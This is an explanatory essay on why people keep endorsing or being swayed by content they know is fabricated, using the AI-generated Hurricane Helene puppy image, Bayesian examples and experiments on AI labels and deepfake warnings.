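# Why audiences keep endorsing content they know is fabricated

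## What does it mean to endorse something known to be fabricated?

Fabricated content is text, image, audio or video that presents as fact an event, statement or document that never occurred or existed. People endorse such content when they approve, share or defend it, or when they continue to back the person who spread it. People who endorse content usually believe it, but some keep a picture up or keep repeating a story after others have shown them that it is made up. Psychologists and political scientists were studying this behaviour before AI image and video tools existed, and those tools have since made fabricated content very cheap to produce. The behaviour matters for policy because one common response to AI fakery is to tell audiences where content came from, on the assumption that they will act differently once they know.

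A picture from October 2024 is a good test case. Hurricane Helene hit the south-eastern United States in late September, leaving an estimated 225 people dead and hundreds more missing, according to *Image of distressed child holding puppy amid flooding appears AI-generated* (2024), a check by the British charity Full Fact. Posts on X showing a crying girl in a life jacket, holding a wet puppy in a boat, drew millions of views. The girl did not exist, and PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site, found that her shirt, the dog's markings and the boat changed across three versions of the scene. The image-forensics researcher Hany Farid told Gattuso, in *Viral Images of Girl and Puppy in Hurricane Recovery Are AI-Generated*, that the boat's slatted floor did not fit the perspective of a natural photograph.

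Mike Lee, a Republican senator from Utah, shared the picture with the words "Caption this photo". He deleted the post after users pointed out that the image was fake, according to a report in the AI Incident Database. Amy Kremer, who represents Georgia on the Republican National Committee, had written that the picture was seared into her mind, and she left her post up. "I don't know where this photo came from and honestly, it doesn't matter," she wrote, in a post that Huo (2024) quoted for the American broadcaster NPR in *AI-generated images have become a new form of propaganda this election season*. According to Know Your Meme's *AI Generated Rescue Images From Hurricane Milton*, she also wrote that people were going through much worse than the picture showed, and that she was leaving it up because it was "emblematic" of their pain.

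Knowingly endorsing a fabricated picture means accepting that it is fabricated and backing it anyway. This differs from being fooled, which means taking the picture for a photograph, and from not caring, which means letting the question of its origin drop, perhaps without ever forming a view. Lee was probably fooled, but Kremer is harder to classify. 404 Media's *Hurricane Helene and the ‘Fuck It’ Era of AI-Generated Slop* reported that she knew the image was fake, which would make hers a knowing endorsement. In her post, however, she wrote that she did not know where the picture came from. Someone might also write that after seeing the objections and declining to look into them, or because they disliked admitting a mistake, and one post is not enough to tell which it was. 404 Media also observed that some people understood the image to be AI-made and kept using it because it captured a politically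 useful "vibe". This is plausible, but it is a reporter's reading of social media and comes with no count.

Satire is not fabricated content in the sense used here, because it does not present anything as fact. When Hurricane Milton reached Florida soon afterwards, users mocked Kremer with AI pictures of their own. Ettinger, writing for the Daily Dot, describes one in which an alligator comforts a crying girl on a boat, and nobody who shares it is claiming that the scene happened. The distinction is not always this clear. Huo also describes AI images of Donald Trump cuddling cats and ducks, which spread after he amplified baseless claims that Haitian immigrants in Ohio were eating pets. Those look like fan art, and Renée DiResta, who studies online influence at Georgetown University, told Huo that people use such images to signal support for a candidate. A photorealistic image of Taylor Swift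 endorsing Trump is harder to classify. The art historian Ara Merjian told Huo that the same scene drawn as a comic would have caused no scandal. A workable test is whether the person sharing the image, or a good part of the audience, treats it as a record of something that happened.

### Four things a label might change

If a platform puts a "made with AI" notice under the girl and the puppy, the notice could change four different things in a viewer, and studies of labels vary in which one they measure.

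| Outcome | What it covers | In the Helene case |
|---|---|---|
| Belief about origin | Where the content came from and how someone made it | Is this a photograph or an AI image? |
| Belief about the event or claim | Whether the thing shown or asserted is true | Did this girl lose her family? Were children stranded by the flood? |
| Attitude | Approval or disapproval of the people and policies concerned | Did the Biden administration handle the disaster badly? |
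| Behaviour | What the viewer does | Sharing, deleting, donating, voting |

The captions that Gattuso collected differ in how much they depend on the image being real. Philip Anderson, a right-wing account holder with more than 130,000 followers, wrote that the girl had lost her family in the hurricane. That claim is false because the image is synthetic and the girl never existed. Buzz Patterson, a writer for the conservative site RedState, posted a similar image and added that the government had failed again. His claim may be right or wrong, but showing that the image is synthetic does not refute it. PolitiFact's verdict of "False" applied only to the claim that the picture was an authentic photograph.

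An AI label, a visible notice that someone made or altered content with AI, directly affects only the top row. It affects the lower rows only if the viewer draws further inferences, and the viewer can stop at any row. Huo mentions one study in which fact checks of Trump changed Americans' beliefs about particular facts but not their opinion of him. Lee's case provides evidence only about behaviour. He took the post down, but nobody knows whether he thought any better of the federal relief effort afterwards.

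### The belief-updating model

Much of the case for labels assumes that people who are told content is fabricated will discount it and change their judgement and behaviour accordingly. This belief-updating model is naturally expressed in Bayesian probability, the standard theory of how strongly a piece of evidence should change a belief. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that cognitive scientists often define information in terms of uncertainty, following the mathematician Claude Shannon, and that this definition has much in common with Bayesian ideas.

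Suppose a viewer thinks there is a 20% chance that a politician took a bribe. A video then appears in which the politician confesses. We can calculate the viewer's new belief in three steps.

1. Turn the starting probability into odds. A 0.20 chance of guilt means odds of 0.20 to 0.80, or 0.25.
2. Multiply by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the politician is guilty than if the politician is innocent. Guilty people confess on camera far more often than innocent people do, so let the ratio for a genuine video be 20. The odds become 0.25 × 20 = 5.
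3. Turn the odds back into a probability: 5 / (5 + 1), or about 0.83.

Now suppose the viewer knows for certain that the video is a deepfake, meaning a realistic AI-made or AI-altered recording of something that did not happen. A forger can produce a confession just as easily whether the politician is guilty or not. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, the odds stay at 0.25, and the viewer ends at 0.20, exactly where they began. (The ratio could even fall below 1. If the viewer reasons that people with real evidence have no need to forge any, the forgery is a small point in the politician's favour.)

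Most viewers are in neither position. They have seen a label, or a reply from a stranger, and they are fairly sure. For a viewer who is 80% sure that the video is fake, the answer is a weighted average of the two results: 0.8 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.83, which comes to about 0.33. The same sum for other degrees of confidence gives this:

| How sure the viewer is that the video is fake | Resulting probability of guilt |
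|---|---|
| 0% | 0.83 |
| 50% | 0.52 |
| 80% | 0.33 |
| 95% | 0.23 |
| 100% | 0.20 |

This assumes that the percentage on the left is the viewer's settled view after weighing everything, including how believable the confession seemed. If so, a viewer at 0.33 is making no mistake. The fabricated video has affected their judgement, as it should, because they still give it one chance in five of being real. But a viewer who says "I am certain this is fake" and still answers 0.33 would need to explain that answer.

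Psychologists use the term "continued influence effect" for the broader pattern in which misinformation keeps shaping people's reasoning after a retraction. In its strict sense, the term applies only when the person also accepts the retraction. Desai, Madsen and Pilditch (2020), in *The rational continued influence of misinformation*, object that existing theories implicitly treat the effect as an error in reasoning. A related paper, *Source reliability and the continued influence effect of misinformation*, points out that this assumption overlooks the source of the retraction. A sensible person asks how reliable that source is and whether it is independent of the source that made the original mistake. For instance, when a newspaper withdraws its own story, readers learn that the newspaper makes mistakes, so they have reason to think the withdrawal might also be mistaken.

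In the bribery example, two viewers can both reason correctly and still respond differently to the same AI label, because they hold different beliefs about the platform. Suppose each starts out 30% sure that the video is fake, which puts their belief in guilt at 0.64. The first viewer thinks the platform labels 90% of fakes and wrongly labels 10% of genuine videos. After seeing the label, this viewer is about 79% sure the video is fake, and belief in guilt drops to 0.33. The second viewer thinks the platform is careless or partisan, and that it labels 60% of fakes but also 40% of genuine videos. This viewer becomes only 39% sure the video is fake, and belief in guilt drops only to 0.59.

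The Bayesian model shows that some lingering influence can be reasonable, but not that any given person arrived at theirs by reasoning. Desai and colleagues found that many participants held the assumptions that would make lingering influence rational, but very few could carry out the full update the model calls for.

Floods put frightened children into boats whether the government responds well or badly. Under the model, even a genuine photograph of the girl and the puppy would therefore have had a likelihood ratio close to 1 on whether the Biden administration had failed, and learning that the picture was synthetic should hardly have changed a careful viewer's opinion of the administration. An attitude that doesn't change after a label is not, by itself, evidence of bad reasoning. Kremer was partly right, because the suffering was real and the evidence for it did not depend on her picture.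 But the model cannot explain why anyone would then want to keep the picture. By calling it "emblematic", Kremer seems to defend it on moral or symbolic grounds rather than as evidence.

### Recordings, arguments and the limits of an AI label

The confession video loses all its force once the viewer knows that AI made it, but plenty of AI-made content would lose very little, because it offers the audience something different. *Deepfakes, Fake Barns, and Knowledge from Videos* explains that many philosophers think photographs and videos give *perceptual* evidence, which is close to seeing for oneself and carries more authority than another person's word. That authority depends on a camera having been there to record the event, and an AI label means that none was.

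An argument is different because the reader can examine its reasons directly. Suppose a language model writes an essay claiming that disaster relief should go out as cash instead of supplies, because cash arrives faster and families know what they need. Learning that a model wrote the essay doesn't make those reasons any better or worse. Authorship still matters when an essay relies on facts the reader cannot check, or on experience the author claims to have had. "I ran a shelter for ten years" is worthless as testimony if a machine wrote it. Otherwise, a reader who finds the essay just as persuasive after learning that a machine wrote it has not obviously made a mistake.

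A recording can also mislead viewers about its origin and still leave them with a true belief. Someone who concluded from the puppy picture that Helene had caused terrible distress was correct, though the picture gave them no good reason to think so. *Real Fakes*, a paper on the epistemology of online misinformation, argues that fakes can interfere with knowledge even in cases like this, because they damage the person's warrant, roughly the grounds that turn a true belief into knowledge.

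AI origin and falsity are therefore separate properties, and they overlap only loosely in Full Fact's own work. *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK*, its study with the University of Westminster, examined 112 AI-made or AI-altered items that had circulated in Britain between January 2025 and March 2026. The researchers judged that 94 of them created a substantively false or misleading impression and that the other 18 were only narrowly inaccurate. They separately rated 66 of the 112 as having little or no potential to cause the kinds of harm they looked for, such as unrest, fraud or damage to health. All of these items had been collected as misinformation, whereas a sample of everything people make with AI would include many adverts, illustrations and holiday cards that mislead nobody.

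Content can also mislead without being fabricated. In its annual report, Full Fact (2026) observes that the misleading use of genuine information is more common than outright fabrication. Its staff looked at more than 50 local election leaflets containing a chart or graphic and found at least 14 that were unsourced, poorly supported or otherwise misleading about how people were likely to vote. An AI label would not help a voter spot a bar chart that distorts a real poll number. A harm-based label, which marks content as misleading or false however it was made, could cover the chart, but someone would first have to judge whether the claim is true.

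### How common AI fakery has become

The best recent figures on false AI content come from fact-checkers' caseloads, and they are rising. Full Fact suspected AI in four of the checks it published in November 2024 and in at least 27 in October 2025. By October 2026, according to Full Fact's *What's the harm?* (2026), false content generated with AI made up nearly a quarter of everything the charity checked. The share is lower in the EU and Norway, where *After Ceuta, disinformation fuels racism and religious intolerance* (2026), a monthly report from the European Digital Media Observatory, counted 1,525 fact-checking articles by 35 organisations in September 2026. AI-made or AI-manipulated content featured in 235 of them, or 15%, the same share as in June.

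None of these numbers measures what people see, because fact-checkers choose their cases. Full Fact cautions that its counts do not necessarily reflect how prevalent AI content is. The gap between a quarter and 15% may owe as much to those choices as to any difference between Britain and its neighbours. The evidence is clearer on how people rate their own ability to detect AI content. In a YouGov poll for Full Fact in March 2026, only 3% of British adults said they find it very easy to tell whether a video is genuine or AI-generated. When most of the others see a suspicious clip, they presumably fall in the middle rows of the bribery table, where a label from a source they trust ought to make a real difference to what they believe.

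## Does an AI label change what people believe, think or share?

The simplest way to test an AI label is to show everyone the same content and change only what they learn about its author. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment of this kind with 1,601 Americans. Each participant read a short message, written by OpenAI's GPT-4o, in favour of a policy on geoengineering, imported medicines, pay for college athletes or the legal liability of social media platforms. Some participants were told that the message came from an "expert AI model trained in U.S. policy", others were told, falsely, that a human policy expert had written it, and the rest saw no author. Everyone rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading.

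The messages raised support by 9.74 points on average, with no detectable difference due to the AI label. Support rose 0.11 points more with the AI label than with no label, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true effects that would fit the data) from −1.73 to 1.96. Compared with the human expert label, the AI label did 1.04 points worse, with an interval from −2.89 to 0.80. The labels also made no significant difference to how accurate readers thought the message was, how confident they felt about the policy, or how willing they were to share the message. Readers had noticed the AI label, since 94.6% of those who saw it believed that an AI was the author. Across the AI and human groups together, 92.0% believed the label they saw.

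The result was null, but its interval includes the possibility that the AI label reduced the message's 9.74-point effect by up to 1.73 points, or 18%. Because 31% of the people who saw no label already assumed that an AI had written the text, the label changed beliefs about authorship for only about 64 readers in every 100. Adjusting for this raises the upper limit to about 2.7 points, or 28%. The data therefore rule out that people disregard an argument entirely when they learn an AI wrote it, but they could still discount it by a tenth or a fifth.

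The messages were also an unusually easy case for an AI author. The researchers corrected the factual errors by hand, so nothing in the text was fabricated. Gallegos and colleagues explain in a 2025 preprint of the study that they had GPT-4o argue from evidence and expert endorsement, and that they picked issues on which few people hold firm views because people without firm views are the easiest to persuade. The word "expert" in the label may have reassured people as much as "AI" put them off. The researchers ran the study in July 2024 on Prolific, which pays people to take surveys and whose users know AI-written text fairly well. The study did not test a bare "made with AI" notice under content such as an angry post about a hurricane.

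A British study with a better sample also found no effect on opinion, but it did find one on perceived accuracy. For *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) surveyed 3,861 people from a panel recruited at random from postal addresses across Great Britain. Participants read an article about universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work, on a page that looked like BBC News. For half of them, the article ended with a notice that ChatGPT had generated it. Those readers rated the article 0.163 points less accurate on a five-point scale, or 4.1% of the scale's range, and were slightly less interested in learning more about the policy. Their support for basic income was only 0.022 points lower on a five-point scale (p = 0.616), which implies a 95% confidence interval of about −0.11 to 0.06.

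AI labels may have a small effect on opinions that neither study could have detected. Reading a persuasive message moved Americans' opinions by just under 10 points out of 100. If a label makes readers trust such a message 4% less, it should reduce that shift by about 0.4 points. Gallegos and colleagues had planned their sample to detect a difference of 3 points.

The British team also asked half of the participants to look at a short explanation of generative AI before they read anything else. The researchers expected this to make the label more damaging, but it had the opposite effect. The published estimates imply that the label lowered the article's perceived accuracy by about 0.24 points among people who had not read the explanation, and by only about 0.08 among those who had. Among participants who answered a question about their familiarity with generative AI, 53% had heard little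 or nothing about it or were not sure. The team suggests that the drop in perceived accuracy came partly from unfamiliarity, in which case it may well be smaller now than it was in mid-2024.

### Belief in the claim

An AI label also makes readers rate news headlines as less accurate and makes them less willing to share them, whether the headlines are true or false. In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, Altay and Gilardi (2024) showed 1,976 Americans 16 headlines each, half of them true and half false. ChatGPT had written half of the 16. The label "Generated by Artificial Intelligence" lowered ratings of accuracy and willingness to share by 2.66 percentage points, compared with 9.33 for a "False" label. Ratings also fell for human-written headlines that the researchers deliberately mislabeled as AI-generated.

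A second experiment, which also included British participants, showed why. Some people read a definition saying that AI had only polished the wording, others that it had written a first draft, and others that it had chosen the topic and written the whole article. The label lowered belief among people who read the last definition and among those who got no definition. It did not lower belief when the definition left a human in charge. Without a definition, readers assume that nobody checked the story. An unchecked story does deserve less trust, but the label gave them too little information to judge whether anyone had checked it.

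When a post includes an image, its claim often depends on that image, so an AI label can do more to undermine it. *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 7,579 Americans in late 2023. Each participant saw one social media post with an AI-made image that journalists or fact-checkers had flagged as misleading. The experiments compared harm-based labels, process-based labels, which describe only how the content was made, and hybrids of the two. Participants rated how likely they were to engage with the post, did an unrelated task, and then rated how much they believed the post's main claim.

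| Label | Change in belief, in standard deviations | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| "AI-generated" (October) | −0.14 | −0.24 to −0.03 |
| "False" (October) | −0.23 | −0.33 to −0.12 |
| "Manipulated" (October) | −0.27 | −0.37 to −0.16 |
| "Altered" plus "misleading" (December) | −0.28 | −0.38 to −0.18 |
| "AI-generated" plus "misleading" (December) | −0.34 | −0.44 to −0.24 |

A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread around the average. If answers follow a bell curve, a drop of 0.14 standard deviations moves a typical viewer from the middle of the unlabelled group to about its 44th percentile, and a drop of 0.34 moves them to about the 37th. These shifts are small, but some participants said they had missed the label at first glance, so the effect was presumably larger among people who read it.

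The hybrid label had a larger effect than either of its parts alone, but a smaller one than their sum. The published coefficients for December imply that "AI-generated" alone lowered belief by about 0.23 and "misleading" alone by about 0.21. These add up to 0.44, whereas the hybrid lowered belief by 0.34. The shortfall in belief is within the margin of error, but the same pattern was clear when participants rated the credibility of the image itself. One likely reason is that many viewers already take "AI-generated" as a hint that the claim is false, so the two cues overlap. Participants reported that the AI label at least somewhat helped them judge whether the content was true, though it contained no information about that.

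That inference works well enough on misleading images, which were the only kind in these two experiments. It goes wrong when an AI picture illustrates a true story. In *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*, a preprint reporting two experiments with 11,044 people, labels on AI images in political news posts lowered belief in the posts even when the claims were true. LeeYouk (2026), in *Unspectacular Feed*, describes a similar result from Höltervennhoff and colleagues, whose participants became more sceptical of true claims when a labelled AI image accompanied them. (Labels can also affect how people judge the content that has none, which is a separate problem.)

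The most worrying result for labels comes from an experiment in China, where an AI notice made false posts more credible. In spring 2024, researchers showed 433 people eight posts about food safety and disease prevention, written by GPT-4 in the style of the social network Weibo. Four were accurate and four repeated debunked rumours. Some posts, chosen at random, carried a red notice at the top warning that the content "was detected as being generated by AI". The notice lowered the credibility of the accurate posts by 0.21 points on a five-point scale and, on the published estimates, raised that of the false posts by about 0.71 points.

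Without the notice, participants rated the accurate health posts about 0.84 points more credible than the false ones. With the notice, they no longer distinguished between the two. The false posts scored 0.09 points higher, a gap too small to count as a difference. The researchers suggest that the notice led readers to think of machines as objective, which made the false posts more credible, and also as cold and poor at explaining, which made the accurate posts less credible. They add that people in China view AI more favourably than people in the West do.

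A simpler explanation is that readers may treat AI as a moderately reliable source and give any post with the label a middling score. This would raise the scores of posts that had looked bad and lower the scores of those that had looked good. The false posts' scores had plenty of room to rise because the researchers had deliberately chosen posts that scored below 2.5 out of 5 in a trial run. As this explanation would predict, the label raised the scores of false food safety posts by about 1.4 points among people with milder views of AI, compared with 0.7 among people with more hostile views. For disease prevention, attitudes to AI made no clear difference to the increase.

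This is one experiment with eight posts, and its finding on false posts conflicts with the American and British work, in which labels lowered belief in false claims. It should be repeated before anyone bases policy on it. The drop for accurate posts is much less surprising, since Altay and Gilardi also found one, as did Wang and colleagues.

### Sharing, liking and commenting

Wittenberg and colleagues asked about engagement separately from belief, and the two did not change together. The table shows the change in each stated intention, in standard deviations, for all labels pooled and for the plain "AI-generated" label.

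| Intention | All labels, October | "AI-generated", October | All labels, December | "AI-generated", December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share | −0.15 | −0.04 | −0.11 | −0.07 |
| Like | −0.17 | −0.02 | −0.09 | −0.03 |
| Look for more information | −0.11 | −0.03 | −0.08 | −0.02 |
| Comment or reply | −0.07 | 0.03 | −0.03 | 0.03 |

None of the figures for the plain AI label differs significantly from zero. In October, the three labels that did not mention AI all reduced sharing, liking and information-seeking. If the groups were about equal in size, those three labels cut willingness to share by roughly 0.19 on average, compared with 0.04 for the AI label. The contrast was weaker in December, when effects on engagement were smaller overall and many were not significant after correcting for the number of tests. This is moderate evidence that harm-based wording discourages sharing more than the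 plain AI label does.

Two research teams have since reported that AI labels do reduce engagement. Seeger, Wessel and Lehrer (2026), in *AI Content Labeling and User Engagement on Social Media*, ran experiments with 325 and 371 people who looked at Instagram profiles. The labels described the pictures as human-created, AI-enhanced or AI-generated. The researchers separated emotional posts, such as a travel influencer's sunset, from informative ones, such as an explanation of a product. Sørensen, in *AI labels reduce social media engagement*, an article from Copenhagen Business School, gives the drops in emotional engagement compared with the human-created label:

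| Type of post | AI-enhanced | AI-generated |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional | about 24 percentage points | about 46 percentage points |
| Informative | about 13 percentage points | about 27 percentage points |

People were also less willing to like and share the posts. Showing the label only after people had seen the post reduced the penalty for AI-enhanced pictures by about 13 points but did not reduce it for fully AI-generated ones. Wessel told Sørensen that people use social media to connect with people, so they react more strongly when the human element seems to disappear.

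Carney, Riveros and Tully (2026) reached a similar explanation by analysing engagement on TikTok after the platform introduced its disclosure rules and by running eight preregistered experiments. Science Says' *“Made with AI” gets lower engagement*, a newsletter summary of the work, puts the loss at 7 to 8% fewer likes and the TikTok dataset at 1,135,817 posts from 8,650 accounts. People felt 14.5% less connected to creators who disclosed AI use and thought those creators had put in 15.6% less effort. Carney and colleagues attribute the drop to weaker parasocial connection, the one-sided bond a viewer feels with a creator, rather than to doubts about quality or a general dislike of AI. A disclosure that signals more effort from the creator can limit the drop.

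Labelled TikTok posts may differ from unlabelled ones in ways unrelated to the label, so the experiments matter more than the large dataset. Together they are good evidence that the label itself hurts creators. But the content is very different from the girl and the puppy. A picture of a sunset contains no claim about the world for a viewer to stop believing, and a viewer who withholds a like has changed their mind about the person who posted it.

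The finding isn't universal. LeeYouk cites an experiment in which a label's design changed how much people trusted the label, but its presence made no significant difference to reported engagement. In *Examining the Impact of Label Detail and Content Stakes on User Perceptions*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) varied how much detail a label gave about an AI image and found no change in engagement, though the content's stakes did make a difference. With only 105 participants, their study could easily have missed a modest effect of detail.

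### Why the experiments disagree

The literature review in *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), a paper on how platforms label AI content under EU law, cites some studies in which labels helped counter misinformation and others in which they reduced belief in true claims. Much of the disagreement arises because researchers test different things but call them all labels.

Wording is the best-supported explanation, because several teams varied it while holding the content fixed. A definition that left a human in charge removed the penalty on headlines. The label "AI-enhanced" reduced emotional engagement with Instagram posts about half as much as "AI-generated" did. Florida State University's *New Research on the Effects of AI Disclosure* reports that people found messages labeled "AI-generated" less credible than those labeled "AI-assisted" or "AI-influenced". Given this evidence, the "expert AI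 model" wording in the Gallegos study probably presented the AI favorably, and a less favorable label might have made the messages less effective. The study tested only one AI label, so it can't confirm this.

The medium probably matters too, though the evidence is less direct. An AI label undermines a photograph as evidence but leaves the reasons in an argument intact, which could explain why labels had larger effects on belief in the image experiments. None of these teams tested the same claim as both text and an image, though. The image studies also used misleading posts, while Gallegos and colleagues used accurate ones, so the larger effects could come from the medium, the accuracy of the posts, or both.

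Whether a label appears to work depends on which outcome the experiment measures. With a label, the British readers trusted the article less but supported basic income just as much. The Americans who saw misleading images with a label believed the claims less but were about as willing to share them.

The Instagram figures may overstate how much a labelling rule would harm creators, because Seeger and her colleagues compared AI labels with a "human-created" label, which reflects well on a post on a platform full of AI pictures. Under most labelling proposals, content made by people would carry no label. In the Gallegos study, the AI label did slightly worse against the human label than against no label, although neither difference was significant.

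Differences in sample size may also explain some of the conflict over engagement. The October experiment by Wittenberg and colleagues had about 645 people per group, and its interval for sharing ran from −0.15 to 0.08. An experiment of that size might well miss a 7% drop in likes that a study of a million TikTok posts can detect, so a small real effect could be present in both.

Participants in all of these experiments were at least somewhat attentive when they saw a label. The effects are probably smaller on a real feed, where people are likely to be less attentive. Wessel told Sørensen that, by Meta's own figures, only about 0.006% of users engaged with its AI labels. This understates how many people noticed the labels, because people can read a label without clicking on it.

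### Which null results count against the belief-updating model?

A null result contradicts the belief-updating model only if the label gave people a reason to change their minds, and the label in the Gallegos study didn't. The facts in the messages were correct, people could read the arguments, and the label described the author as an expert. The result is discouraging for anyone hoping that AI labels will protect the public from persuasion, but it isn't evidence about how people treat fabrications, because the messages weren't fabricated.

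The British study found no detectable effect on support for basic income, which is also consistent with the model. Readers did revise their view of the article's accuracy, but most people have other reasons for their opinion of basic income, so finding one article slightly less trustworthy should hardly change it.

The sharing results come closest to contradicting the model. When a label cast doubt on misleading images, viewers believed the claims less but were about as willing as before to share them. However, belief fell by only 0.14 standard deviations. Suppose that a fall of one standard deviation in belief lowers willingness to share by a third of a standard deviation, because people also share things for amusement or out of loyalty. The model would then predict a drop in sharing of about 0.05 standard deviations, close to the observed 0.04. Under that assumption, the lack of a clear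 effect on sharing is compatible with the model.

The same assumption fits the other October labels less well. They lowered belief by about 0.23 on average, so sharing should have fallen by about 0.08, but it fell by about 0.19. People may dislike being seen to share something that carries a public warning, whatever they privately think of it. If so, harm-based labels change behaviour partly through embarrassment, which the belief-updating model leaves out. This is a guess, though, because a stronger link between belief and sharing would also fit both figures within their margins of error.

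In the Chinese study, readers found false posts more credible after learning that a machine had written them. This result is harder to reconcile with the model as policymakers tend to use it, because it contradicts the assumption that people take "AI" as a warning. Readers' ratings changed a good deal, so the result doesn't show that they ignored the label.

None of these experiments can show whether people fully discount fabricated content. Wittenberg and colleagues compared people who saw a labelled post with people who saw it unlabelled, but a full test would also need a group that never saw the post. In the bribery example, a fall from 83% to 33% would make the warning look successful. Only a comparison with people who never watched the confession would show that it still accounted for 13 points of suspicion. Experiments that warn people about deepfake confessions come closer to measuring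 this remaining effect.

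## Why does a video known to be fake still shape judgement?

In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) showed some participants a deepfake confession after warning them that it was fake, while others never heard the confession. The labelling experiments left out this comparison. The warned viewers were more inclined to think the man guilty, including many who agreed that the video was a deepfake.

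### The bribe and the burger

Clark and Lewandowsky, psychologists at the University of Bristol, preregistered three experiments and made their own videos so that nobody could have seen them before. In the first two experiments, Americans watched a 60-second clip that seems to show John Carter, a fictional local government official, talking to a friend in a bar while a hidden camera films him. He says that he "took the money", and he stops talking when someone walks past the table. In the transcript published with their preprint, *Seeing is Believing*, he adds that the cash is in a safety deposit box in Jersey.

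An actor performed the scene, and the researchers made the deepfake by swapping in another actor's face. For the control video, they covered the incriminating words in the genuine clip with slot machine noise. Control viewers therefore saw Carter in the same bar, with the first actor's face, but never learned what he had done.

Before watching the deepfake, some participants read that the video "has been identified and flagged as a deepfake video", followed by a short explanation of the term. Afterwards everyone rated whether Carter was guilty of a crime, from −3 ("definitely not") to +3 ("definitely yes"), with 0 labelled "impossible to say". They then used the same scale to say whether they thought the video was a deepfake.

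In Experiment 1, which had only two groups, the 75 people who saw the deepfake with a warning gave an average guilt rating of 0.87, compared with −0.40 for the 100 people who saw the control video. The warned group also thought Carter was less suitable for public office. When the researchers asked for reasons, 40 of the 75 said he was guilty and cited the video's content. Only 10 gave the warning as their sole reason for answering "not guilty" or "impossible to say".

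Experiment 2 added unwarned viewers, genuine confessions and a general warning that merely reminded people that deepfake videos exist. These were the average guilt ratings:

| Video | No warning | General warning | Specific warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake confession | 2.14 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Genuine confession | 2.18 | 1.49 | 1.29 |
| Control video | −0.29 | not tested | not tested |

Without a warning, the deepfake raised guilt ratings 2.43 points above the control group's. The specific warning cut that increase to 0.91 points, a reduction of a little over 60%.

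The general warning worked almost as well, even though it did nothing to persuade people that this video was a deepfake. They rated its fakeness at 0.18, about the same as the 0.27 from people with no warning, whereas the specific warning raised the rating to 1.88. Under the belief-updating model, people who are much surer that a confession is fake should be much less sure of the man's guilt, but the two warned groups differed by 1.70 points on fakeness and only 0.11 on guilt. However, the groups had only 40 and 34 people, and the margin of error is wide enough that the specific warning could have been more effective than the general one by half a standard deviation.

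In Experiment 3, British participants watched a fictional vegan influencer, Amelia Palmer, apologise to her followers because someone had seen her eating a burger. This time the researchers generated the whole deepfake with AI, using footage of the actor telling an unrelated story. When asked whether someone had really seen her eating the burger, warned viewers gave an average answer of 1.04, compared with 2.00 among people who watched the genuine video unwarned. The experiment had no control video, so the claim that some influence remained depends on assuming that people who had never seen the confession would have answered 0.

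The researchers also showed the specific warning before genuine videos. In Experiment 2, this false warning lowered guilt ratings from 2.18 to 1.29, but 25 of the 38 people who read it still judged Carter guilty because of the video. In Experiment 3, it had no clear effect on judgements of guilt, and hardly anyone seems to have believed it. Fakeness ratings for the genuine burger confession averaged −0.39 with the warning and −0.60 without it, compared with 0.76 for the deepfake with the same warning.

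False claims of fakery can damage real evidence, but this result also shows that people who were warned judged the video for themselves. Of the 52 people in Experiment 1 who saw the deepfake with a warning and thought it was a deepfake, 32 mentioned something about the video itself, such as a visual defect, and only 22 mentioned the warning. Clark and Lewandowsky suggest that people may not have trusted the warning. Relying on the video is also a sensible response to a possibly mistaken notice from an unknown source.

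### How sure were the viewers who accepted the warning?

Clark and Lewandowsky's boldest claim is that the video influenced even people who "knew the video to be fake". To test this, they separately analysed participants who had seen a warning and the deepfake and then said the video was a deepfake. In the table below, the averages for everyone else are calculated from the published figures.

| Experiment | Said it was a deepfake | Their guilt rating | Guilt rating of other warned viewers | Control group |
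|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52 of 75 | 0.87 | about 0.87 | −0.40 |
| 2 | 47 of 74 | 0.43 | about 1.11 | −0.29 |
| 3 | 30 of 50 | 0.67 | about 1.60 | none |

"Knew" is too strong a word for these people. The researchers combined the answers "maybe yes", "probably yes" and "definitely yes", so someone who thought the video was *maybe* a deepfake appears to count as knowing that it was. In Experiment 2, 19 of the 47 had read only the general warning and had not been told that this particular video was fake.

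A video ought to have a little influence on anyone who is not quite sure it is fake, as the earlier bribery example showed. To estimate how much doubt would explain the results, suppose that guilt ratings move in proportion to belief, so that someone who gives the video a 30% chance of being genuine lands 30% of the way from the control group's rating to the unwarned group's. For Experiment 2, that gives a rating of −0.29 + 0.3 × 2.43, or 0.44, and the actual rating was 0.43. Many people who answer "maybe yes" or "probably yes" must have about that much doubt, so Experiment 2 can be explained without anyone reasoning badly.

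Experiment 1 is harder to explain by doubt about whether the video was fake. It had no unwarned group, but we can use the 2.14 from Experiment 2, which used the same deepfake. For doubt to produce the 0.87 in Experiment 1, viewers would need to have given the video a 50% chance of being genuine, and someone that unsure should have chosen the midpoint instead of saying it was a deepfake. Viewers who said it was a deepfake also gave the same average guilt rating as those who didn't. In Experiments 2 and 3, people who accepted that the video was fake were less convinced of guilt than the others, as you'd expect if doubt explained the ratings.

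This calculation is rough, since ratings on a seven-point scale are not probabilities and people who accept a warning may differ from people who don't. A better test would keep only the viewers who answered "definitely yes", but there can't have been many of them in subgroups of 52, 47 and 30. Even with the looser definition, the result in Experiment 2 only just reached significance (p = 0.036), and the true effect could be anywhere from almost nothing to 0.85 standard deviations.

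The attention check may also have exaggerated the video's influence. The researchers excluded anyone in the deepfake groups who couldn't say where Carter had hidden the money, which he reveals in the last few seconds. Someone who stopped listening because the video was fake would have failed. Experiment 1 began with 222 responses and ended with 100 people in the control group and 75 in the warned group. If the groups started out equal, the warned group lost about 36 people and the control group about 11. Some of those 36 may have been the people who discounted the confession most.

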